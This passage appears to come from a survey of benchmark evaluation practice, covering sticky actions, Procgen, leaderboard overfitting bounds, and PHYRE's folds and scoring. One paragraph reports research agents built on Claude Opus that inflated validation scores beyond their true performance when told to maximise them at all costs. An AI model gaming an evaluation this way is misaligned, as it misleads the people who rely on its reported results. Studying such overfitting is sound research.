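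Zhang and colleagues recommended keeping training and test data separate even when the environment is random, because an agent can score well with sticky actions and still overfit. Their evidence comes from one kind of maze and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show how often added randomness fails elsewhere.

### CoinRun and levels generated from seeds

Following this advice requires unseen levels, and the Atari games have few. The version of the Arcade Learning Environment that introduced sticky actions also gave access to the games' alternative modes and difficulty settings, which Castro lists among the resources for studying generalisation. The Sonic benchmark divided the existing levels of the Sonic games into training and test sets, but agents had trouble generalising from so few levels, and progress was hard to measure.

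Procedural generation solves the supply problem by having a program build the levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and tries to reach a coin at the far right. The program uses a seed to draw a difficulty from 1 to 3, then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles occur. The same seed always produces the same level. With 2³² possible seeds, designers can make training and test sets of almost any size, and overlaps are very unlikely.

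Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited set where nearly every episode used a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. They repeated everything with five seeds and tested the trained agents on new levels without further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with two neural networks, the small one that DQN used and a larger one called IMPALA.

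| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the two networks score only 1.3 percentage points apart on the levels they were trained on, and a team that compared only those scores might call it a tie. On unseen levels the difference is nearly 10 points. With 100 training levels, the networks look equally good on either measure, so whether a benchmark reveals a difference can depend on the size of the training set. Cobbe and colleagues used 500 levels in their later experiments because agents overfitted substantially at that size, which left room to detect improvements from better methods.

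Their results also qualify the pessimistic conclusion from the mazes by showing that randomness during training can help an agent generalise. When they occasionally replaced an agent's action with a random one during training, or rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied, performance on new levels improved more than with any of the standard remedies against overfitting that they tried. Randomness had also helped slightly in the maze experiments, which give no reason to think that it can replace a test on new levels.

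### Procgen's 200-level and 500-level protocols

CoinRun is a single game, and an algorithm might happen to suit it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, which include mazes, platform games and shooters. Each game is deterministic once a level is generated, but agents cannot exploit this by memorising moves if every test level is new to them.

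Procgen has two standard protocols for measuring generalisation. In the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game, by default for 200 million time steps. In the easy setting, meant for researchers with less computing power, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Both protocols test the agent on the game's full distribution of levels, of which the training levels are a negligible part.

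The designers chose 500 levels because generalisation begins at around that size. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents need at least 500 to 1,000 levels to generalise at all. These figures describe the algorithms and networks of 2019. A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that scores poorly on both training and test levels has one too.

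A further experiment imitated Atari training. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent advanced through a fixed sequence of levels each time it succeeded. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This suggests that high Atari scores could also reflect familiarity with particular screens, although the experiment didn't measure how much of those scores familiarity explains.

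CoinRun and Procgen define training and test levels but no validation set, so developers aren't told which levels to use when choosing a learning rate or a network. In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues compared several strengths of each remedy for overfitting and identified the best one from results that included the test levels. The resulting bias is probably small when a score averages thousands of newly generated levels, because the average depends little on which levels were drawn. The bias grows if a team reuses a short fixed list of levels. A team can easily avoid the problem by reserving another range of seeds for tuning, but the protocols don't require this, so readers cannot assume that a published Procgen score comes from levels that weren't used for tuning.

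Procedural generation also requires somebody to choose the distribution, which was already a problem in the work on generalized environments. Procgen's designers were reinforcement learning researchers, unlike the makers of the Atari games, and they calibrated the difficulty to their own baseline algorithm. Castro considers experimenter bias a problem in many recent collections built specifically for reinforcement learning research.

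### The 2020 competition and its four unreleased games

Testing an agent on new levels shows whether it has learned a game, but not whether its developers have tuned the learning algorithm to the 16 public games, which is the environment overfitting that concerned Whiteson and colleagues. A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 tested for both. The organisers created four additional games (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone) and did not give participants access to them.

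Participants could not train agents on games they didn't have, so they submitted training code instead of finished agents, as *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) explains. The organisers ran the code on each game, saved the resulting agent and then scored it. They banned trained agents from the submissions and automatically deleted large files. The rules published by AIcrowd, the company that hosted the competition, limited every submission to 8 million time steps and two hours on one graphics processor for each game. In the generalisation track, agents trained on 200 levels per game and then played 1,000 randomly drawn ones.

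This arrangement controlled several conditions that usually vary between published results, including computing power and the amount of practice. It also required a lot of computation, as the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions and trained more than 172,000 agents.

In the generalisation track, the winning team reached a normalised score of 0.61, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20. On this scale, 0 is roughly what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the maximum. A second track allowed agents to train on unlimited levels, and its ranking was quite different. The team that came second for generalisation came seventh with unlimited levels, and the participant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth for generalisation. Learning quickly from varied levels and generalising from a few are evidently different skills, so the choice of protocol affects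 who wins.

Three details weakened the safeguards. In the second round, the four hidden games counted for half of the score, but the final ranking averaged all 20 games equally, which reduced their share to a fifth. The announced plan for the second round's leaderboard included one hidden game, so teams could learn whether a change helped on it without seeing it. Although AIcrowd had promised to average each finalist's three training runs, the published report gives the best score of the three. Taking the best run favours algorithms with erratic results, since one lucky run is enough. The winner's lead of 0.08 over second place may be too large for this to explain, but second and third place were only 0.01 apart.

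The organisers had also announced plans to release the hidden games afterwards, so the games were meant to stay secret for one competition, as with the 2008 helicopter problem.

### Current practice for Atari and Procgen

Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now a common standard for reinforcement learning agents on Atari games. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the full protocol of Machado and colleagues on 57 games, including all 18 joystick actions and episodes that end only when the game is over. However, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that most research with sticky actions still gives the agent a shorter list of actions chosen for each game, which should make the task easier.

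Because software defaults vary, researchers are likely to use different stickiness settings by accident. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Arcade Learning Environment, documents a stickiness of 25 percent in versions v0 and v5 of its game environments and 0 percent in v4. EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel, defaults to 0 percent. Two teams that both report a score on "Atari Breakout" may therefore have used different settings without noticing.

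Some researchers turn the randomness off. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take in images and text, disables sticky actions and pauses the game while the model computes its answer, though such models can add randomness of their own. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trained an agent in a deterministic game, then tested it with sticky actions to check for memorisation. That check would expose a memorised sequence of moves, but the maze experiments suggest that it could miss other overfitting. *STORI* (2025) instead modifies games such as Breakout and Boxing so that researchers can control different kinds of randomness separately.

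Procgen's easy setting, with 200 training levels, is in regular use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199, tests on levels from 200 onwards, and calls this the standard protocol. But not every Procgen score measures generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports results on the 200 levels its agents trained on, because it studies how well agents learn rather than how well they transfer.

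Studies that properly separate training levels from test levels can still get different results because of how they choose actions during testing. A trained agent usually assigns a probability to each action, and a tester can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared the two rules with identical agents and levels. In the game Miner, agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while purely random play earned 1.17. Always taking the most likely action scored higher in two other games, Fruitbot and Bossfight. Keshari also inspected twelve published code bases, eleven of which tested on unseen levels. All eleven used sampling for agents that assign probabilities to actions, but nine of them did not state this choice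 where the test takes place.

Keshari's comparison with random play also shows how little some agents' learning transfers to new levels. In Heist, where the agent must collect keys to reach a gem, longer training raised the average score on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels, the agents scored 3.00, slightly below the 3.15 of random play. These agents trained on modest budgets, so the figures don't represent the best current methods can do.

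Procgen's choice of test levels also adds variation, because the software picks a different selection each time unless the tester sets a seed. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three such selections, and the p-value for the difference in their scores on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. With the same agents and code, the selection of levels could therefore have determined whether a team reported a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

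## How repeated use of a test set inflates scores (2015–2026)

Most benchmarks have a fixed list of test tasks on which researchers score new agents for years, although Procgen can generate new test levels on demand. The best score on a fixed list is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good the agent is. This inflation can grow much larger when developers use earlier scores to design later agents.

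### The best of twenty equal agents

Suppose twenty agents each have a true success rate of 50 percent. A team scores them all on 100 test tasks, and all outcomes are independent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an agent's score and its true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A single agent has about a 4 percent chance of solving 59 or more tasks, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 60 percent.

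The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If the agent's true success rate is 50 percent and the standard error is 5 points, the best score should be about 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59 percent. A team that publishes that score will overstate the agent's ability by 9 points on average, although each of the twenty scores is unbiased on its own.

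Trying 100 agents instead of twenty raises the expected best score only to 62.5 percent. The number of tasks matters more. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to half a point, and the best of twenty agents scores about 50.9 percent. The inflation is also smaller when the agents solve similar sets of tasks. If all twenty solved the same tasks, they would tie, and choosing the best would not inflate the score.

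### A guarantee for agents fixed in advance

Developers don't know the true success rates, but they can limit how far the scores are likely to be off. Hoeffding's inequality does this for an average of n independent results that each lie between 0 and 1. For one agent that its developers fixed before seeing any test score,

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

With k agents, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities. This step is called the union bound, and it gives 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting that expression equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

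ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 500 tasks and δ = 0.05, a single agent's score is within 6.1 points of its true rate with at least 95 percent probability. For 100 agents, all the scores are within 9.1 points, and for 10,000 agents, within 11.4. The margin grows slowly with the number of agents, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm. The guarantee also holds for agents that resemble one another, since the union bound doesn't require independence.

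### Why the guarantee fails when scores guide development

Hoeffding's inequality, like Seldin's argument about unbiased scores, applies only to an agent that doesn't depend on the particular test tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain that this condition fails once developers choose each new agent based on earlier scores. For example, a team may extend agent 1's design if it scores 62 percent but drop the design if it scores 58 percent.

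The union bound still works if it covers every agent that the team might have built, including those it would have built after different scores. A score on 500 tasks has 501 possible values, so there could be 501 different second agents, 501² third agents, and so on. After 100 rounds, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 79 points, which is useless. The possible error now grows roughly as √(k/n) for k rounds and n tasks, apart from a logarithmic factor.

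Blum and Hardt used a "boosting attack" to show that errors of this size can occur. The attacker submits k random lists of answers to n yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are hidden. It keeps every list that scores at least 50 percent, then builds a final list from the majority answer to each question among the kept lists. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on this test set, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

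On 500 questions, the final list's expected score is about 60 percent after 100 random lists and 79 percent after 1,000, using a normal approximation. The best of 1,000 lists fixed in advance would score only about 57 percent. On new questions, the final list would still score 50 percent, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. A team that keeps every change that raised its test score, then combines those changes, is doing a milder version of something similar.

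### The reusable holdout

Two remedies from 2015 limit how much developers learn from each test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a procedure called Thresholdout. (A holdout set is another name for a test set.) The organiser keeps the holdout set and answers developers as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, a noise level and a budget.
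2. A developer submits an agent, and the procedure computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, to which the procedure adds a little random noise, the developer gets back the training score. This reveals only that the training score was about right.
4. If they differ by more, the developer gets the holdout score plus random noise, and the budget falls by one.
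5. When the budget reaches zero, the procedure stops answering.

The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are the test items. When no single item has much influence on the answers, a developer cannot use those answers to fit an agent to particular items. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of agents tested can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the training score is misleading only a limited number of times.

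However, the proof requires a very large holdout set. For 100 agents, a tolerance of 10 points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of one, the published formula gives about 1.4 million items. The formula is not tight, so the procedure may work with far fewer, but the proof does not cover a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. Agents that memorise their training tasks, like the maze agents of Zhang and colleagues that scored perfectly in training and badly on new mazes, would also use up the budget almost at once.

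### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt designed their remedy for competitions such as those on Kaggle, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. They required only the best score so far to be accurate, rather than the score of every submission.

The Ladder compares each new score with the best published one. Suppose the best is 60 percent and the organiser has set a step of 2 points. A submission that scores 61.4 percent beats the best by less than the step, so the participant sees 60 percent again. A submission that scores 62.6 percent beats it by more than the step, so the Ladder publishes its score rounded to the nearest multiple of 2, which is 62 percent.

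With steps of 2 points, the published score can rise at most fifty times. Between rises, participants learn only that a submission was not clearly better. This allows far fewer possible sequences of feedback than a leaderboard that reveals every score, so the union bound becomes useful again. Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound again depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, but the cube root makes it weaker than the guarantee for agents fixed in advance.

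A second version of the Ladder needs no preset step size and publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores under Kaggle's usual method became strongly inflated, while scores under this version stayed within the range that chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, while the evidence that it protects rankings from overfitting comes from the attack.

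*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout can protect a benchmark whose test tasks are public, because developers can run the tests themselves and see every score.

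### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These results describe the worst that repeated testing could do. To find out what it had done in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, and followed the original labelling instructions.

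"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on newly collected test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain such drops, since a test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about 1 point.

Newer models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set was approximately 1.69 times accuracy on the old one, minus 72.7 points. By this formula, a model with 90 percent on the old test set falls to about 79, and one with 95 percent falls to about 88, so a lead of 5 points grows to more than 8. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The order of the models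 hardly changed on either benchmark.

Harder images would explain both the drops and the stable order. If a new test set replaces a tenth of the easy items with items that no model can solve, every score falls and the ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues showed that the choice of images alone can move average accuracy by about 14 points. For each candidate ImageNet photograph, they measured what share of paid workers agreed that it showed the intended category. They then assembled several test sets from a single pool, all with correct labels. Models averaged 2.1 points above their original accuracy on the images with the highest agreement, and 11.8 points below it on images whose agreement roughly matched that of the original set.

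The study does not rule out overfitting in which years of tuning inflated all models' scores by about the same amount, because the ranking would also have held in that case. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the same collection as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions usually have a second test set, because Kaggle randomly divides the test data into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for both parts but see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used the gap between the two scores to measure overfitting in 120 competitions, most of them with thousands of submissions.

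The study found little score inflation from repeated use of the test set. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was between −2 and +2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. The TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge received 24,263 submissions on a public set of 3,171 examples, yet its leading submissions did slightly better on the private data. In Allstate's competition, also heavily used, the public scores of the top tenth of submissions were about 1 point too high.

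Some overfitting probably occurred. Many competitions had more large gaps than chance alone would predict, especially among the top submissions, although the statistical test relied on idealised assumptions. Five competitions had much larger average gaps, and all five had very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. One had 90 public examples, and another had thousands of brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

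Averages over a whole competition can also hide what happens to its leader. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge on Higgs boson data in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private data. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Researchers have proposed reasons why overfitting has been so mild. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues added that people may build such similar models that they compare few truly different candidates on a test set. Their data did not favour either explanation.

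### Later tests of the reassuring results

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly. They trained eight models on each of five benchmarks, using 30 random splits per model and 30 random hyperparameter combinations per split, for a total of 36,000 training runs. On each split, they compared the test score of the combination that did best on the validation set with that of the combination that did best on the test set. The table gives the difference, averaged over the eight models.

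| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.6 | two neighbours swapped |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 4,076 | 1.3 | two neighbours swapped |
| MNIST-1D (synthetic signals) | 4,000 | 1.1 | none |
| RTE (textual inference) | 2,767 | 1.8 | none |

Inflation was generally larger on the smaller benchmarks, though these also differ in difficulty. The rankings held because every model gained a similar amount. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, the rankings held much less well, and 18 of the 40 models moved up. A table that mixes the two practices is therefore unfair even when the inflation is only a point or two. The rankings are also averages over 30 splits, whereas most published benchmarks have one. On a single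 split, tuning all eight models on the test set reversed an average of 1 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs, which was less than the ordinary variation between splits.

Automated developers can run far more experiments than people, which could lead them to overfit more. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with research agents built on the language model Claude Opus. The agents repeatedly changed training code on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts on each. When they saw only a validation score after each attempt, that score stayed close to the score on data they never saw. They did just as well when told only whether the new model beat the previous best.

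When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A second agent, which received only a short description of the strategy and the training data, could not reproduce these false gains. In the ordinary runs, by contrast, descriptions of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were usually enough to reproduce the result. Bertran and colleagues take this as evidence that honest strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of particular test items.

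*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) challenges the idea that developers are protected because they unknowingly follow the Ladder. That idea assumes a single ranking, but many benchmarks publish a score for each group of tasks. A submission that is mediocre overall can still be the best under some weighting of those groups, so many more submissions reveal something about the test set. With a fixed number of groups, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of groups is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

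Allouah and Duchi also ran a version of the boosting attack on records from four language-model benchmarks. The simulated developer made thousands of systems that chose at random, for each prompt, which of two existing models would answer. It then combined the promising ones by majority vote. With one overall score as feedback, the final system took first place on the reused data in 49 percent of trials on average. With scores for each group of tasks, this rose to 95 percent. The final system never came first on held-out data. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development comes close to it.

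### Why agent benchmarks have less protection

The reassuring studies mostly used test sets with thousands of examples. Benchmarks for agents often have a few hundred tasks or fewer, because each attempt can take many steps. For one of their experiments with limited feedback, Bertran and colleagues calculate a guarantee that scores are off by at most 4.7 points after 50 attempts and seven improvements on 5,000 examples. With 100 tasks, the same formula gives 33 points. The number of tasks can also exaggerate the size of a test set if many of them are similar. A hundred puzzles from five templates may resemble the brain recordings from seven people, since an agent that happens to suit one template gains on twenty puzzles.

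A trained image classifier normally gives the same answers each time, so luck affects its score only through the choice of test images. An agent that samples its actions can also score differently from run to run on the same tasks. If an agent has a 50 percent chance on each of 100 tasks, its best score in twenty runs will average 59 percent, the same as the best score among twenty such agents run once each. This variation between runs also weakens the protection that comes from similarity, because even identical agents get different scores. Averaging several runs of each agent reduces it, but tuning on too few seeds leaves much of it in place. No number of runs removes the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains.

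Automated search adds a further risk. Fregonara and colleagues tried hyperparameters at random and warn that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps. The research agents studied by Bertran and colleagues learned from earlier scores without overfitting much, but they had at least 5,000 validation examples and normally could not see them. When the test tasks of an agent benchmark are public, a developer, or a program that searches for better prompts and tools, can read the record of each failed attempt and add a fix for that task. This is closer to the condition in which Bertran and colleagues' agents did overfit.

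## PHYRE's deterministic simulator and ten fixed folds (2019)

PHYRE, short for "physical reasoning", is a benchmark of physics puzzles that combined safeguards earlier benchmarks had offered separately. The Atari collection had separate games for tuning, and CoinRun had levels that were new to the agent but no validation set. Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research gave PHYRE a deterministic simulator, unseen test tasks, a validation set and ten fixed splits, and specified how to compare two agents across those splits. Inspired by physics-puzzle video games, they looked for tasks that are simple for people but were hard for the AI methods of the time.

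### Puzzles with a single action

Each puzzle is a two-dimensional world of balls, bars, standing sticks and jars. Black and purple bodies never move, while the others fall under gravity, collide, and slide with a little friction. In every puzzle, the goal is to make a green body touch a blue or purple one for at least three seconds.

The agent sees the starting scene as a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each with one of seven values that identify the kind of object there. It does not receive exact positions, masses or velocities, since a person looking at the scene could not perceive them either. It acts once by adding one or two balls before the simulation starts. The simulator rejects the action if a ball would overlap another body or extend past the edge, and a rejected action does not count as an attempt.

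After a valid action, the world runs until the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. The agent then learns whether it succeeded and can look at images of what happened. If it failed, the puzzle resets and the agent may try again, for up to 100 attempts per puzzle.

PHYRE has two difficulty tiers. In PHYRE-B, the agent adds one ball, so an action is three numbers, two for position and one for radius. In PHYRE-2B, it adds two balls, so an action is six numbers. Each tier has 2,500 tasks, 100 from each of 25 templates. Later researchers mostly used the easier tier, PHYRE-B. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) notes that PHYRE-2B had received little attention.

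The designers also checked that the tasks were solvable, because an impossible task would lower every agent's score regardless of ability. They looked for stable solutions, meaning actions that still work after a shift of half a pixel in any of eight directions. Checking every action was impossible, so they sampled actions at random for each task until a statistical test gave enough evidence to decide whether stable solutions made up more than a set fraction of valid actions. That fraction was one in 100,000 for PHYRE-B and one in a million for PHYRE-2B.

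### Within-template and cross-template testing

PHYRE measures generalisation in two settings. In the within-template setting, the agent trains on some tasks from each template and is tested on others from the same templates. Tasks from the same template share a design but differ in the size, position and angle of their bodies. In the cross-template setting, tasks are split group-wise by template, so every test task comes from a template that the agent never trained on.

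*DeepPHY* lists the same set sizes for both settings of PHYRE-B: 1,600 training, 400 validation and 500 test tasks. Each template has 100 tasks, so a cross-template test set consists of five complete templates. A within-template test set draws its 500 tasks from all 25 templates, with an average of 20 from each.

### The protocol step by step

The evaluation protocol has six parts.

1. The simulator is fully deterministic.
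2. A deterministic procedure divides the tasks into training, validation and test sets in ten different ways, one for each fold.
3. Developers choose hyperparameters by using the validation tasks only.
4. They then train the agent again with the chosen settings on the training and validation tasks together, which gives it 2,000 tasks to learn from instead of 1,600.
5. They run the retrained agent on the fold's test tasks and record one score. Ten folds give ten scores.
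6. To compare two agents, they pair the scores fold by fold and apply a statistical test.

The released software makes the second step easy to follow. According to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a developer starts training by naming a setting, such as "ball_cross_template", and a fold number. Two teams that enter the same name and number work with the same tasks without having to publish or copy a list, though they should use the same version of the package.

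Fixed folds also save later teams from rerunning old agents. Bakhtin and colleagues published every baseline agent's score on every fold, so a team with a new agent can run it on the same ten folds and pair its scores with the published ones, even years later. If the team used its own random splits, it would have to retrain the baselines on each one.

Tuning and test tasks are separate only within a fold, so a validation task in fold 0 may be a test task in fold 1. If the folds were drawn independently, about 87 percent of fold 0's validation tasks in the within-template setting would appear in at least one other fold's test set. A team that chooses a learning rate on fold 0 and applies it to all ten folds has therefore tuned partly on test tasks. Tuning separately in each fold avoids this but requires about ten times as much tuning.

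### AUCCESS rewards early solutions

The main score, AUCCESS, depends on how many attempts an agent needs. Let sₖ be the percentage of test tasks that it has solved after at most k attempts. AUCCESS is a weighted average of these percentages for k from 1 to 100:

AUCCESS = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k).

The weights shrink as k grows. The first attempt has 15 percent of the total weight, and the first ten together have 52 percent. The weights add up to log 101 because the intermediate logarithms cancel.

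The same cancellation gives a simple formula for an agent that solves every task on attempt m. Its success percentage is 0 before that attempt and 100 from then on, so

AUCCESS = 100 × (1 − log m / log 101).

An agent that solves every task on attempt m scores 100 for m = 1, 85 for m = 2, 65 for m = 5, 50 for m = 10 and only 0.2 for m = 100, the last attempt allowed. Trying thousands of actions until one works therefore scores close to zero, as the designers intended for a benchmark of efficient learning.

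A single score can still hide large differences between agents. An agent that solves half the tasks on the first attempt and never solves the others scores 50, as does one that solves every task on attempt ten. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore also published the percentage of tasks solved within ten attempts and the full success curves.

### Five baseline agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested five agents:

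- **RAND** tries random actions and does no training.
- **MEM** remembers actions. In training it tries 10,000 random actions on every training task and ranks them by how many tasks each one solves. At test time it tries them in that order. In the within-template setting, it keeps a separate ranking for each template and is told which template a test task belongs to.
- **MEM-O** does the same but updates the ranking after each test task (the O stands for online).
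- **DQN** uses a neural network. It shares its name with the Atari algorithm, but a PHYRE puzzle takes only one action, so the network simply predicts whether a particular ball will solve a particular scene. It trains on the results of 100,000 actions per task.
- **DQN-O** continues to train the network on the results of each test task before it moves to the next.

At test time, every agent except RAND ranked the same 10,000 candidate actions. Ranking more candidates generally improved the score up to a point, after which the gains levelled off or reversed. A later agent that ranks 100,000 candidates could therefore beat DQN partly because of the larger number, even on identical folds.

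The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUCCESS over the ten folds. Within templates, online updates did not help, so the two online agents worked best with no updates, which made them identical to MEM and DQN.

| Setting | RAND | MEM | MEM-O | DQN | DQN-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE-B, cross-template | 13.0 ± 5.0 | 18.5 ± 5.1 | 22.8 ± 5.0 | 36.8 ± 9.7 | 56.2 ± 10.5 |
| PHYRE-B, within-template | 13.7 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | same as MEM | 77.6 ± 1.1 | same as DQN |
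| PHYRE-2B, cross-template | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 2.3 | 4.9 ± 3.1 | 23.2 ± 9.1 | 39.6 ± 11.1 |
| PHYRE-2B, within-template | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 0.2 | same as MEM | 67.8 ± 1.5 | same as DQN |

On PHYRE-B, DQN scored 77.6 on new tasks from familiar templates but only 36.8 on tasks from unfamiliar templates. The drop is evidence that much of what DQN learned was specific to the templates it trained on. With only the within-template setting, DQN would have looked close to mastering the puzzles.

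DQN-O's much better cross-template score of 56.2 combines generalisation to new templates with fast learning within them. The agent learns from test tasks as it completes them, which the rules allow. Each test set has 100 tasks from each of its five templates, so a template that was unfamiliar at the start becomes familiar during the test.

The scoring also slightly favours online agents. To save computation, Bakhtin and colleagues calculated each agent's whole success curve from one run with up to 100 attempts per task. The percentage for one attempt therefore comes from an agent that had already learned from up to 100 attempts on each earlier task. An agent limited to one attempt per task would have had much less experience. A proper measurement would require a separate run for each attempt limit.

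MEM's within-template score of 2.4 is strangely low. Random guessing scored 13.7 on the same tasks, and a ranking learned from the same template should do at least as well. The score also conflicts with Bakhtin and colleagues' remark that the within-template setting was much easier for every agent except the random one. A software fault could explain this. The score is weak evidence of how well memorised actions work within a template.

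### Why scores vary more across templates

DQN's standard deviation on PHYRE-B was 1.1 points within templates, while DQN-O's was 10.5 across templates. Both tests had 500 tasks, so test size cannot explain the difference, but they differed in the number of templates. A within-template test includes all 25 templates in every fold, so its difficulty hardly changes, whereas a cross-template test includes only five, which may happen to be easy in one fold and hard in another.

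RAND learns nothing, so the choice of training tasks does not affect it. Its standard deviation was also about ten times larger across templates (5.0) than within them (0.5), so most of that extra variation must come from the test tasks. For agents that learn, the training templates also change from fold to fold, which can add to the spread.

The individual scores on PHYRE-B's ten cross-template folds show how much this matters. The last column ranks the differences between DQN-O and DQN from smallest to largest.

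| Fold | RAND | DQN | DQN-O | DQN-O minus DQN | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.78 | 43.69 | 68.59 | 24.90 | 8 |
| 1 | 12.42 | 30.96 | 48.67 | 17.71 | 4 |
| 2 | 18.18 | 43.05 | 66.71 | 23.66 | 7 |
| 3 | 12.42 | 43.91 | 59.95 | 16.04 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 22.77 | 49.16 | 26.39 | 9 |
| 5 | 22.50 | 44.40 | 65.60 | 21.20 | 6 |
| 6 | 11.73 | 34.53 | 51.00 | 16.47 | 3 |
| 7 | 13.29 | 39.20 | 65.73 | 26.53 | 10 |
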